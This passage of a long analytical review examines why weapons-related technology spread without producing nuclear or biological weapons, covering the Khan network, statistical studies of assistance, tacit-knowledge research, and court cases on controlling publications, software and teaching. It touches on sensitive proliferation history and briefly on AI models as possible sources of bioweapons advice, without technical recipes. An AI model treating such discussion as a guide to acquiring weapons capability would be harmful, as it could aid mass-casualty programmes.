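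Kemp concludes from his history that governments can't regulate technology out of reach, so they should work on the reasons states want nuclear weapons. They should try to reduce security threats and, where the motive is prestige, try to make the bomb a disgrace, as he thinks they did with chemical and biological weapons. He told MIT News that the few dictators who built chemical weapons were "universally shunned" and eventually fell. Iraq fits this poorly, because it kept buying precursors abroad while it was using chemical weapons, and its government survived until the invasion of 2003. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes Kemp as proposing to rebalance policy away from over-dependence on supply controls, which is milder than his title.

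### Badly run programmes

Kemp's finding that many countries could make centrifuges raises the question of why so few have bombs. He thinks most of these capable countries were content with the capability and valued their ties with countries such as the United States more than a weapon. But he also told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, which is hard. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed for political and bureaucratic reasons, and he accepts that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

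The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2011) argued that civilian nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons. Critics of Atoms for Peace, by contrast, assume that foreign help increases this capacity, and that more help increases it more. Hymans's later book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, is among the works behind the finding that regimes dependent on one leader and his patronage seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others and to succeed less often.

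Foreign help could plausibly harm a nuclear programme in such a country. A ruler who appoints managers for their loyalty may not learn that a project is failing, and foreign contractors who keep an imported plant running can hide the failure for years. This kind of explanation is risky because any programme that fails will look badly managed afterwards. Comparing types of regime partly guards against this, because researchers can classify a government as personal rule without knowing how its nuclear programme turned out.

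Export controls could be very effective against a badly run programme, which will probably make nothing if it has to make everything itself. But if foreign help weakens such programmes, export controls might push a government to build the skills it lacked.

### Why the spread of technology did not spread the bomb

*Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (Montgomery, 2025) gives a general explanation of why technology so often spreads without producing weapons. A state first gains access to the technology, which Montgomery calls diffusion. It then has to put the technology into use (adoption) and fit it into the rest of its programme (integration). Meanwhile, other states respond by trying to contain the effects (stabilisation). Export controls and sabotage can interfere with diffusion, but most of the obstacles come later. Drawings and machines arrive without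 the tacit knowledge of the people who designed them, and they depend on suppliers, materials and engineers that the new owner may lack.

Kemp tests this on the Khan network, the case where diffusion should have done the most damage. The plans that Khan stole were for a design that Urenco had already abandoned. They were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not include the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to follow them and had to change all its plans for enrichment. Kemp estimates that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, while countries that developed their own simple machines took two years on average. Pakistan had some centrifuges running by 1978, so the six years presumably run until it completed the design it finally adopted.

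Khan's customers had to work with the same difficult centrifuge. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. The network's buyers were also easier to watch because they all used the same parts. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory to a German-owned ship. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

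That bold conclusion depends on what these countries would have done without Khan. The two-year average comes from countries that managed to build centrifuges unaided. Pakistan, Iran and Libya might have needed far longer, or might never have started. Montgomery's own evidence that they lacked skilled people and industry supports this possibility. That evidence is also hard to reconcile with Kemp's claim that nearly all states can now build centrifuges unaided. Montgomery is more convincing on the narrower point that stolen drawings and second-hand parts were much less useful than accounts of a nuclear "Wal-Mart" suggested.

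He expects the same obstacles to limit newer technologies. Anyone can copy the digital files for a 3-D printed component, but using them takes suitable machines, a lot of tacit knowledge and special powders, some of which are already under export control. Orders for the powders might then warn of a weapons programme, as orders for aluminium tubes once did. He thinks artificial intelligence could help a weapons programme design components quickly, and could also help analysts find its factories. He predicts that these effects will roughly cancel out, but he bases this more on analogy with earlier technologies than on evidence about the new ones.

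### Sensitive assistance

Statistical studies test whether countries that received help went on to acquire nuclear weapons more often. For *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) collected cases of "sensitive assistance" between 1945 and 2000, in which a more advanced state helped a country design or build a weapon, gave it significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. He excluded scientific exchanges, uranium mining, and research and power reactors, and required two sources for every case.

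Twelve countries met the definition, and three of these recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan) acquired nuclear weapons in the same period, a rate of 25%. Six of the other 144 countries in the data also acquired them, a rate of 4%.

Countries that received sensitive assistance differed from others in many ways, so Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year and compares that chance across otherwise similar countries. After he controlled for income, industry, trade, democracy, lasting rivalries and alliances with nuclear powers, sensitive assistance raised the annual chance by 711%, or to about eight times as high. Among the 18 countries that actively pursued weapons, it raised the chance by 338%, or to a little over four times as high.

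An eightfold rise in a tiny risk may still be small. The data contain nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years, or about 0.15% a year. At that rate, a country would have a 3% chance of acquiring weapons within twenty years, compared with 22% at eight times the rate. The estimates are also very imprecise. By the usual formula, Kroenig's standard errors imply a range from about 2 to 28 times for all countries, and from barely above 1 to 17 times for those that pursued weapons.

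He then tried to make the comparison fairer by pairing each year of an assisted country with the most similar year of an unassisted one. Before the pairing, the assisted countries had a substantial industrial base in 75% of the years and the unassisted ones in 23%. Afterwards the figures were 75% and 73%, and the estimated effect of assistance rose to more than 1,200%. Pairing can balance only measured factors, and the data don't directly measure how determined a government was to get the bomb. An unusually determined government would have sought help harder and also worked harder on its own.

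Some of the coding is also open to question. Pakistan counts as a recipient from 1974 because of the reprocessing plant that France later refused to complete. Chinese help would have qualified Pakistan anyway, but not until the 1980s. Kroenig writes that suppliers repeatedly turned Egypt away, yet he lists it as a recipient because of French help with reprocessing in 1980.

### Civilian cooperation and training

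Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more ordinary help, using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann concluded that even apparently harmless assistance, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying a research reactor, makes a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. He argued that trained people and civilian equipment reduce the expected cost of a weapons programme, so a government that later feels threatened will be more tempted to start one.

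This claim is close to the one that Carrigan made and Shariati attacked, and it drew responses in the journal that published it (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010). Its measure is crude because it counts agreements without recording how much equipment or training changed hands under each one.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested the suspicion about civilian technology differently, by studying countries that were building or running nuclear power reactors. He distinguished three ways such a programme might lead to a bomb. It could provide the means, in which case countries with reactors should start weapons programmes more often and complete more of them. It could create a nuclear bureaucracy that lobbies for weapons, which should lead to more starts. Or it could give political cover for buying sensitive equipment, which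 should lead to more completions. He found no significant increase in either starts or completions.

Miller accepts that reactors increase a country's technical capacity, but thinks political effects offset this. A power programme buys regularly from foreign firms, employs scientists whom intelligence agencies can watch, and usually has inspectors on site, so a secret weapons programme alongside it is easier to discover. The country also has more to lose from sanctions. Governments created most of these restraints because they feared that reactors would lead to bombs, so his result partly reflects the conditions attached to supply and does not justify dropping them. With so few cases, there could also be a moderate effect even though his result isn't statistically significant.

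Both findings can be true. A country can sign many agreements and train many scientists without building a power station, and it will then attract less attention than one with reactors.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) comes closest to testing the effect of knowledge alone. They studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, much of which is training, and call it the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. According to Miller's summary of the literature, countries that received IAEA aid related to the fuel cycle, the steps that prepare reactor fuel and deal with it after use, were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons.

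An international agency has less reason than a government to favour allies, which reduces one source of bias. But countries choose what help to ask for, and a government already considering weapons has good reason to ask for training on the fuel cycle. Its interest in weapons may therefore have come before the training.

| Kind of help or programme | Outcome measured | Association found |
|---|---|---|
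| Weapon design, weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant | Acquiring weapons | About 8 times the annual chance; about 4 times among countries that pursued weapons |
| Civilian nuclear agreements, including training | Pursuing weapons, and acquiring them | Both more likely |
| IAEA technical aid related to the fuel cycle | Pursuing or acquiring weapons | More likely |
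| A nuclear power programme | Pursuing weapons, and acquiring them once a programme exists | No significant increase |

### Few cases, chosen recipients and uniform rules

The small number of nuclear states limits all these studies. Statisticians often advise having at least ten events for every explanatory variable in a model of this kind. Kroenig's fullest model has nine variables, and its data include nine countries that acquired weapons.

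A rough calculation with Kroenig's totals illustrates the difficulty. If assistance made no difference, and chance alone decided which nine of the 156 countries got the bomb, at least three of the nine would be among the twelve recipients about 2% of the time. If a historian decided that the help Pakistan received should not count, there would be two successes among eleven recipients, and chance would produce at least two about 12% of the time. One judgement about one country can therefore turn fairly strong evidence into weak evidence. Kroenig reports that his own results, which also use the timing of each case, held up when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan in turn. That is reassuring, but it doesn't answer the doubt about having nine variables.

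Adding newer cases can also mislead. North Korea received Pakistani help with enrichment and tested its first device in 2006, after Kroenig's data end, so an updated tally would count it as a fourth success for assistance. But Montgomery points out that the device used plutonium and that Khan's network did not materially speed up the test.

Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann found that governments give civilian nuclear aid to strengthen allies, to befriend the enemies of their enemies, and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided the choice. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig found that suppliers' strategic position mattered most, and that they were more likely to give sensitive nuclear help to a country with which they shared an enemy. A country with a dangerous enemy has its own reasons to want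 the bomb, so some of the apparent effect of assistance is probably due to that threat. Kroenig's model controls for rivalry, but only by recording whether a country had at least one lasting rival, not how threatening that rival was.

Other choices could push the estimate in the opposite direction. Montgomery observes that the states that seek help are often those least able to use it. If so, the average recipient gains less than a competent state would from the same help.

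None of these models measures export controls, which is the greatest difficulty in using them to study controls. A supplier regime applies much the same rules to most buyers at the same time, so no comparable group of countries escaped them. Researchers can compare periods, but the nuclear regimes expanded their lists in 1992, just after the Cold War ended, when several countries' reasons for wanting weapons also changed. The regressions measure what happened when suppliers gave help. To conclude that refusing help prevents weapons, researchers must assume that the buyer could not have got the same thing elsewhere or made it at home. For centrifuges, Kemp's histories are evidence against that assumption.

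### Goods or knowledge

Kroenig's figures cannot separate the effects of equipment and expertise, because the three successful recipients got both. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained Israeli scientists, handed over a weapon design and let observers watch its tests. The Soviet Union sent China plant components and trained Chinese technicians. China gave Pakistan enriched uranium, a weapon design and enrichment technology, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working.

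Iran and Libya are on the same list of recipients, but they got mostly parts and drawings from Khan, and their enrichment work went slowly or failed. Five countries are too few to establish a rule, and the three that succeeded had allies as well as teachers. Still, the contrast suggests that working alongside experienced people made the equipment useful, which fits Montgomery's account of tacit knowledge. The evidence that training alone leads to weapons is weaker, because countries already interested in weapons may have sought the training.

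Domestic ability seems to have mattered more than either kind of import. In Kroenig's model, a country that made its own steel and had a large electricity supply was about thirty times as likely to acquire weapons in a given year as one that did not, a much larger effect than that of assistance. The successful programmes in Kemp's study relied on the same kind of ability. Controls on goods should therefore work best against countries with little industry, which have to buy what they cannot make, and should become less effective as industry spreads. Controls on knowledge would make most sense for sustained help from specialists in enrichment, reprocessing or weapons, while Miller's results give little reason to restrict the ordinary training that comes with a power reactor.

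## Interview and archival studies of unwritten know-how

The statistical studies suggest that countries made better use of foreign equipment when experienced people came with it, but the data do not show what those people knew. Sociologists and historians have tried to find out by interviewing former weapons scientists and reading their programmes' records. They mostly conclude that published knowledge was not enough, because much of the work depended on tacit knowledge.

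### Designers who could not write the textbook

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons can to some extent be uninvented, contrary to what people often say. A designer's skill disappears if the designer dies without training a successor, even though physics textbooks will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. After a gap of perhaps two generations, a government would still have the documents but would have to recreate the skill by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why this should be easier than it was the first time.

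MacKenzie sets out their evidence at length in *Knowing Machines*. The two researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and specialists in computer modelling. They discussed only unclassified matters and asked how people worked rather than how particular weapons were built. The designers said their computer models were approximations, and that it took experience to know which results to trust. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer with a background in relevant physics needed about five years to become useful. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty.

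These witnesses had a stake in the answer. Some of the testimony came from the laboratories' long campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and MacKenzie suggests treating it with some skepticism. The interviewees had also spent their careers on highly refined weapons, and it is less clear how much judgement simpler weapons require.

The history of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs, provides evidence that doesn't depend on designers' accounts of their own work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on the purification of plutonium, but many worked on engineering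 that the physicists had expected to be simple. Oppenheimer's estimate was defensible if it referred only to theory, since three physicists later produced a credible design on paper in the Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory needed the rest of its staff mainly to turn a design into a bomb.

Later programmes were not faster, although they had more written information. The Soviet Union tried to copy an American bomb using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, this took four years, slightly longer than the original American project. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with scientists who had worked on it, and took longer still. By MacKenzie's dates, China needed about nine years and India about ten.

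Those dates are weaker evidence than they look. Making the nuclear material took far more money and labour than designing the weapon, so the dates may mostly reflect how long it took to build the plants. The countries also differed greatly in wealth and urgency. The first tests of the overseas programmes known by the mid-1990s all seem to have worked, though one would expect at least one to have failed if the skill were so local. MacKenzie accepts these successes as evidence against a strong version of the thesis.

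Less evidence supports the claim that skill can be lost, because no nuclear state has stopped weapons work for two generations. Interviewees said that during a voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left and the others came to trust their calculations too much. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how weapons change with age. A clearer case came in the early 2000s, when the United States tried to resume making a material used in its Trident warheads. Specialists had retired, and the work ran into trouble and rising costs, according to Alex Spelling in a roundtable by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *H-Diplo*. Some writers on disarmament now build on the idea, including Ritchie (2023), who in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

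MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to overstate their thesis. Anyone starting again would know that the task was possible. Some of the skill exists outside weapons laboratories, especially in the nuclear power industry. And someone who could buy the material might be able to build a crude weapon quickly and with less skill. They therefore still regarded control of nuclear material as the key part of nonproliferation policy.

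### Five biological programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, asked similar questions about biological weapons in an article, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), and extended the argument in a book of the same title two years later. She worked on the subject for more than a decade, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where part of the Soviet programme had been located. She interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists and used unpublished archives. The book compares two large state programmes with two smaller ones and with the programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995.

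She counts a programme as successful only if it produced a weapon, including a means of delivery, that could cause mass casualties. The table is based on the accounts of the book in Eden and colleagues.

| Programme | Main obstacles | Outcome by her definition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No unified management, repeated reorganisation, low priority | Working weapons that did not meet the military's needs |
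| Soviet Union | Political interference, scattered teams, secrecy, falsified results | Weapons from known agents, none from genetically engineered ones |
| Iraq | Staff chosen for loyalty, fear, interruptions | No working weapon |
| South Africa | A director who used the resources for personal gain | No working weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Little expertise, secrecy, loss of skill when it moved site | No working weapon |

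Some of these obstacles concern skill. Microorganisms change, and they react to small differences in handling that a written protocol may not mention. Staff who mastered a procedure in one place often could not make it work in another. Both superpowers suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams.

Most of the obstacles are managerial, though, because people pass on tacit knowledge only if they meet, trust each other and stay in their jobs. Secrecy prevents much of this. After the Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons in 1972, the Soviet Union had to hide a greatly expanded programme, and in the next twenty years it failed to produce the engineered weapons it wanted. The treaty has no inspectors, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it did real damage to weapons programmes by driving them underground. Similarly, in the nuclear literature, Dennis's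 *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists institutions able to manage a large construction project among the things a would-be nuclear state needs, along with uranium and physicists.

Kathleen Vogel, her closest collaborator, studied the analysts who assess these threats. According to Philip Egert's review in the roundtable, she found that they favour technical factors, such as materials and equipment, and neglect the social conditions in which people use them. In 2015 the United States cited both women's research in a paper on tacit knowledge that it submitted to a meeting of the convention's members.

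### What the interviews cannot establish

A scientist who explains why a programme failed is also explaining part of his own career. He can more comfortably blame politicians, secrecy and bad managers than his own mistakes, and these are the obstacles that come up in the interviews. The accounts may still be true, but people whose work was illegal also have reason to play down what they achieved.

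Archives only partly correct for this. Soviet staff sometimes faked results to satisfy their superiors, so a report written at the time is not necessarily more truthful than a later memory. The archives are also incomplete and, like the case histories, cover only programmes that came to light.

Jacques Hymans, whose work on badly run nuclear programmes supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's general view, complained in the roundtable that she had not made clear what counts as success. He doubts that South Africa's programme failed, because it supplied poisons to the government's death squads, which was its main task. He also pointed to an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility in 1979 that might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. She replied that her definition was in a footnote and that an accident is not a weapon. Her reply addresses the definition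 better than it addresses his underlying worry, since a programme can fall short of what its generals wanted and still be very dangerous.

Hymans also asked how a programme as badly organised as the Soviet one had achieved anything. She answered that some directors and politicians had overcome the obstacles. That may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory can then explain success under bad management as easily as failure. Alexander Montgomery wanted a table that scored every programme on every factor. She thought the factors interact too much for this, and that a table might oversimplify them. With five programmes and at least eight factors, a table could not have separated the factors' effects.

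The interviews are stronger evidence that acquiring the necessary skill was difficult than of how difficult it was. Several programmes with ample money and materials fell short, and people on both sides of the Cold War described similar problems, which they are unlikely to have all invented.

### Free publications and scarce people

If reading is not enough, governments gain little by censoring journals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes restrictions on publication. She discusses a controversial bird flu experiment that took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, and the resulting article was eight pages long, too short to teach anyone the laboratory practice behind it.

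The argument that documents are not enough is strongest for readers who start with little. A trained team that lacks a single method may find it in an article, as Iraq's chemists did when they combined publications and patents with training abroad. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the book but disagrees with its position on publication restrictions. The interviews can't settle this disagreement, because they show that documents were insufficient but not that they were useless.

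The same finding is a problem for controls on goods, because if experienced people are the scarcer input, a list of equipment regulates the wrong thing. MacKenzie thinks policy concentrated on materials partly because they are tangible. Montgomery replies that American policy has caught up and that recent strategy documents give expertise equal weight.

Skilled people are in some ways easier to control than documents, because nobody can copy them, they are few, and replacing them takes years. Uranium was controllable for some of the same reasons, and the consultants of 1946 counted teams of skilled workers among the physical advantages of the United States. Because people have rights, a government cannot decently forbid its former weapons scientists to travel, but it can pay them to stay.

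### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its nuclear weapons and tons of nuclear material were poorly guarded, and many of its weapons scientists had no work. The United States responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which secured weapons and materials, gave research grants to senior weapons scientists, helped open closed nuclear cities, and arranged partnerships between Russian scientists and Western companies.

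Carrigan (2007) writes in *Learning to build the bomb* that, fifteen years later, US government reports and academic studies agreed that the re-employment projects had made slow progress. Many scientists moved to the West, but the feared exodus to hostile states never happened, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan had nuclear programmes at the time and presumably needed the expertise.

If the grants reached people slowly, something else probably kept many of the others from going. Jobs in the West may have done as much as the grants. Carrigan's explanation is that successful nuclear states almost never recruit foreigners for significant work, and instead send their own scientists abroad for training and then bring them home. This is too strong as a general rule, since German engineers helped Iraq with centrifuges and Chinese technicians worked at Pakistan's enrichment plant. It does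 fit South Africa, which had five of its laboratory heads trained at an American national laboratory.

If Carrigan is right, the US programme should have focused on people going to Russia to train rather than on scientists leaving. Russia trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. She wants governments to tell the IAEA who is going where to train. Miller found that nuclear power programmes rarely lead to weapons, which suggests that most of these trainees would be harmless and that the reports would produce many false alarms.

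If much of the skill in biology belongs to a team, re-employing the team together on civilian work also preserves its ability to return to weapons. Spelling notes that such projects therefore need close oversight. Splitting up the teams would destroy more of the skill but would presumably be less popular with the scientists, whose consent the policy depends on.

### Whether the skill can now be bought

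The five biological programmes had all ended by the mid-1990s. Since then, suppliers have built a good deal of skill into products and services. A kit can replace a procedure that once took practice, a robot can do the manual work, and a contract laboratory can do a whole task for a fee. An AI model can answer questions that a novice once had to ask a colleague.

In her book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected the earlier part of this argument. She considers it a mistake to treat new equipment as a black box that anyone can use. Iraq's nuclear programme bought advanced equipment and still needed time to learn to operate it. But Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, pointed out that a much easier method of editing genes had appeared as the book was nearing completion, and asked whether the book's claims would still hold. Montgomery added that the Soviet programme was so badly run that its failure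 with engineered agents is weak evidence of what a competent programme could do.

Whether AI can pass on tacit knowledge depends partly on the kind. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley separates skills that people could put into words, but usually pass on only in person, from skills that nobody can put into words. Iran lost many centrifuges because of a small lapse in how technicians handled the parts, and its engineers had to discover the cause for themselves. Shariati observed that once Carrigan had printed the explanation, it was no longer tacit. An AI model can pass on this sort of tip to anybody who asks, but it can't pass on manual skill, although a robot may make that skill unnecessary.

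The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The Active Site trial suggests that advice from AI models did not replace skill, but Rodriguez and colleagues traced many failures on one task to wrong choices that better advice could have corrected. In the ABC-Bench tests, a robot did the manual work following a model's instructions, though the job was short and well defined.

None of these trials tested the obstacles that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought most important, such as secrecy, mistrust and scattered teams. Automation might reduce them by letting fewer people do the work, since three people have less to coordinate than thousands. It might also create new ones. Work sent to a contract laboratory still depends on the skill of the laboratory's staff, and a customer with something to hide would have to send the order to strangers who may ask what it is for.

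## What happened when governments tried to control knowledge itself

Interviews with weapons scientists suggest that written instructions convey only part of the skill needed to build weapons. If so, a government gains less from stopping a publication than it might hope. Governments have still tried to stop publications, and have also restricted software, teaching and research visits. Several of these attempts led to court cases, and the rulings describe what officials feared and which laws they relied on.

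### The hydrogen bomb article

On 27 February 1979 the editors of The Progressive, an American political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The author, freelance writer Howard Morland, said he had used only public information. The editors thought secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and wanted to prove it. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

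The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified them. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the restriction applies even to data that a private citizen produces without ever seeing a government document.

In his decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that the article contained concepts vital to a hydrogen bomb and absent from the public literature. The physicist Hans Bethe had said the same in a sworn statement. Warren accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", since a country also needs a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid unproductive approaches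 and develop the bomb sooner.

Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. After his offer of mediation came to nothing, he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. To his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

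The magazine soon asked him to lift the injunction on the grounds that the information was already public. The government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the essential concepts. On 15 June 1979 the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin nevertheless kept the injunction, holding that an official's mistake had not put the reports in the public domain. The supplier regimes have a looser public-domain exemption, which would probably have covered the reports while they were on the shelves.

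Warren also dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the same concepts, because they were speculative. He quoted an earlier ruling, which said that readers doubt a reporter's guess but believe an official who is in a position to know. The same reasoning counts against the lawsuit, because by going to court over Morland's article, the government showed readers which of the many guesses in circulation to take seriously.

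Others then published the secret. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. A newspaper also printed a letter to a second senator in which Charles Hansen, another private citizen, set out the secret. The government gave up, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and The Progressive published the article in November 1979, about eight months after Warren first stopped it.

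### Encryption software

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in California, wrote a program for encrypting messages. He described the method in an academic paper, in source code (the version of a program that people write and read) and in English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish, officials told him the program was a munition and he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, they conceded in 1995 that he could publish the paper without a licence.

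The government feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use good encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence. Responsibility for civilian encryption moved to the Commerce Department in 1996. The department's rules exempted most software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already on sale abroad, but they did not exempt encryption software. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners out. Anyone could export source code printed on paper, but they needed a licence to export the same code on a disk.

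In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit struck these rules down by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, meaning government control of speech in advance. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the majority considered hardly any limit. They had 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

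The government answered that source code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can direct a computer without informing anybody. The majority rejected this because people also read source code, and speech does not lose its protection by having a practical use. The judges also noted that the government had not claimed that Bernstein's code would directly endanger national security, the narrow ground on which Warren had stopped Morland's article. But they gave no opinion on the machine-readable version that a computer runs. That question returned in a new form in 2025, when a US rule extended export controls to the weights of some AI models.

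After the ruling, the government asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The full court agreed and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, before the court could decide the case, the government relaxed the rules so that people could publish encryption source code without a licence. This change of policy ended the controls, and the constitutional question remained open.

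Bernstein's program also shows how hard it is to put an idea on a control list. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common mathematical tool that programmers also use for other purposes. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and wrote his program partly to demonstrate that one could turn almost any such function into an encryption system. The code he submitted left out the hash function and could not encrypt anything by itself, but officials still demanded a licence for it. Controlling hash functions too would have restricted a great deal of ordinary computing.

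### A professor and his students

J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, consulted for a small company that had an Air Force contract to develop devices that use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of military drones. Roth knew that this type of funding made the work subject to export controls, and he signed a subcontract that stated this. The contract barred foreign nationals from the project.

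Roth nevertheless brought in a Chinese doctoral student. At first an American student handled the controlled data at the company while the Chinese student worked at the university without them, but the Chinese student eventually received the weekly reports. When Roth proposed replacing that student with an Iranian student, the company objected and a university administrator sent Roth to the export control officer. He told her that the subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled, told him so by email and telephone, and warned him not to take anything from the project on a coming trip to China. In May 2006 he took a paper report, a flash drive and a laptop with project files. Nobody opened the files, but while he was there the Chinese student sent him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

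In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and wire fraud. He received 48 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, and officials described the sentence as a warning to others. The judge said that Roth's actions could have harmed national security (Physics Today's *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (2009)). The law did not require prosecutors to prove actual harm.

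The conviction rested on the Arms Export Control Act, under which the president lists the defence articles that need an export licence. Giving technical data on a listed article to a foreign person counts as supplying a defence service, even inside the United States. Roth argued on appeal that his data were not yet military, because the team planned to test the devices on a commercial aircraft first. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Roth* (2011), holding that the controls apply at every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the items were on the list.

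That second point protects honest mistakes and makes cases like this one hard to bring. The jury was instructed to acquit if Roth had acted in good faith. Prosecutors succeeded because they could prove what he knew from a contract, a signed acknowledgement, marked documents and an officer's warnings. Without such evidence, a professor who had said the same things to the same students would have been far harder to convict.

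### An export licence for a virus paper

During the case against The Progressive, the Federation of American Scientists had warned the court that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced at a conference in Malta that his team in Rotterdam had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory model for human flu. The natural virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. An American team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka had done similar work.

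In December the U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that both teams leave crucial details out of their papers. It reversed itself in March 2012 after looking at the findings more closely and hearing more from the scientists.

By then the Dutch government had stepped in. Many officials wanted to block the paper but had no law for that purpose. According to slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva, published by the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2021), they thought an export licence was the only instrument they had. A 2009 European Union regulation on dual-use exports covered dangerous flu viruses and related technical data, and the health minister told parliament on 7 March that sending the paper's details outside the EU required a permit (CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012)).

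CIDRAP News reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* that Fouchier at first vowed never to request an export licence for a manuscript. He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He applied under protest, received the licence on 27 April and published in *Science* in June.

His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to show that the licence had been unnecessary. It argued that both of the exemptions described earlier applied, because the study was basic research and its methods were already well known. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the judges held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", that courts should read exemptions strictly, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves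 whether their work is basic research.

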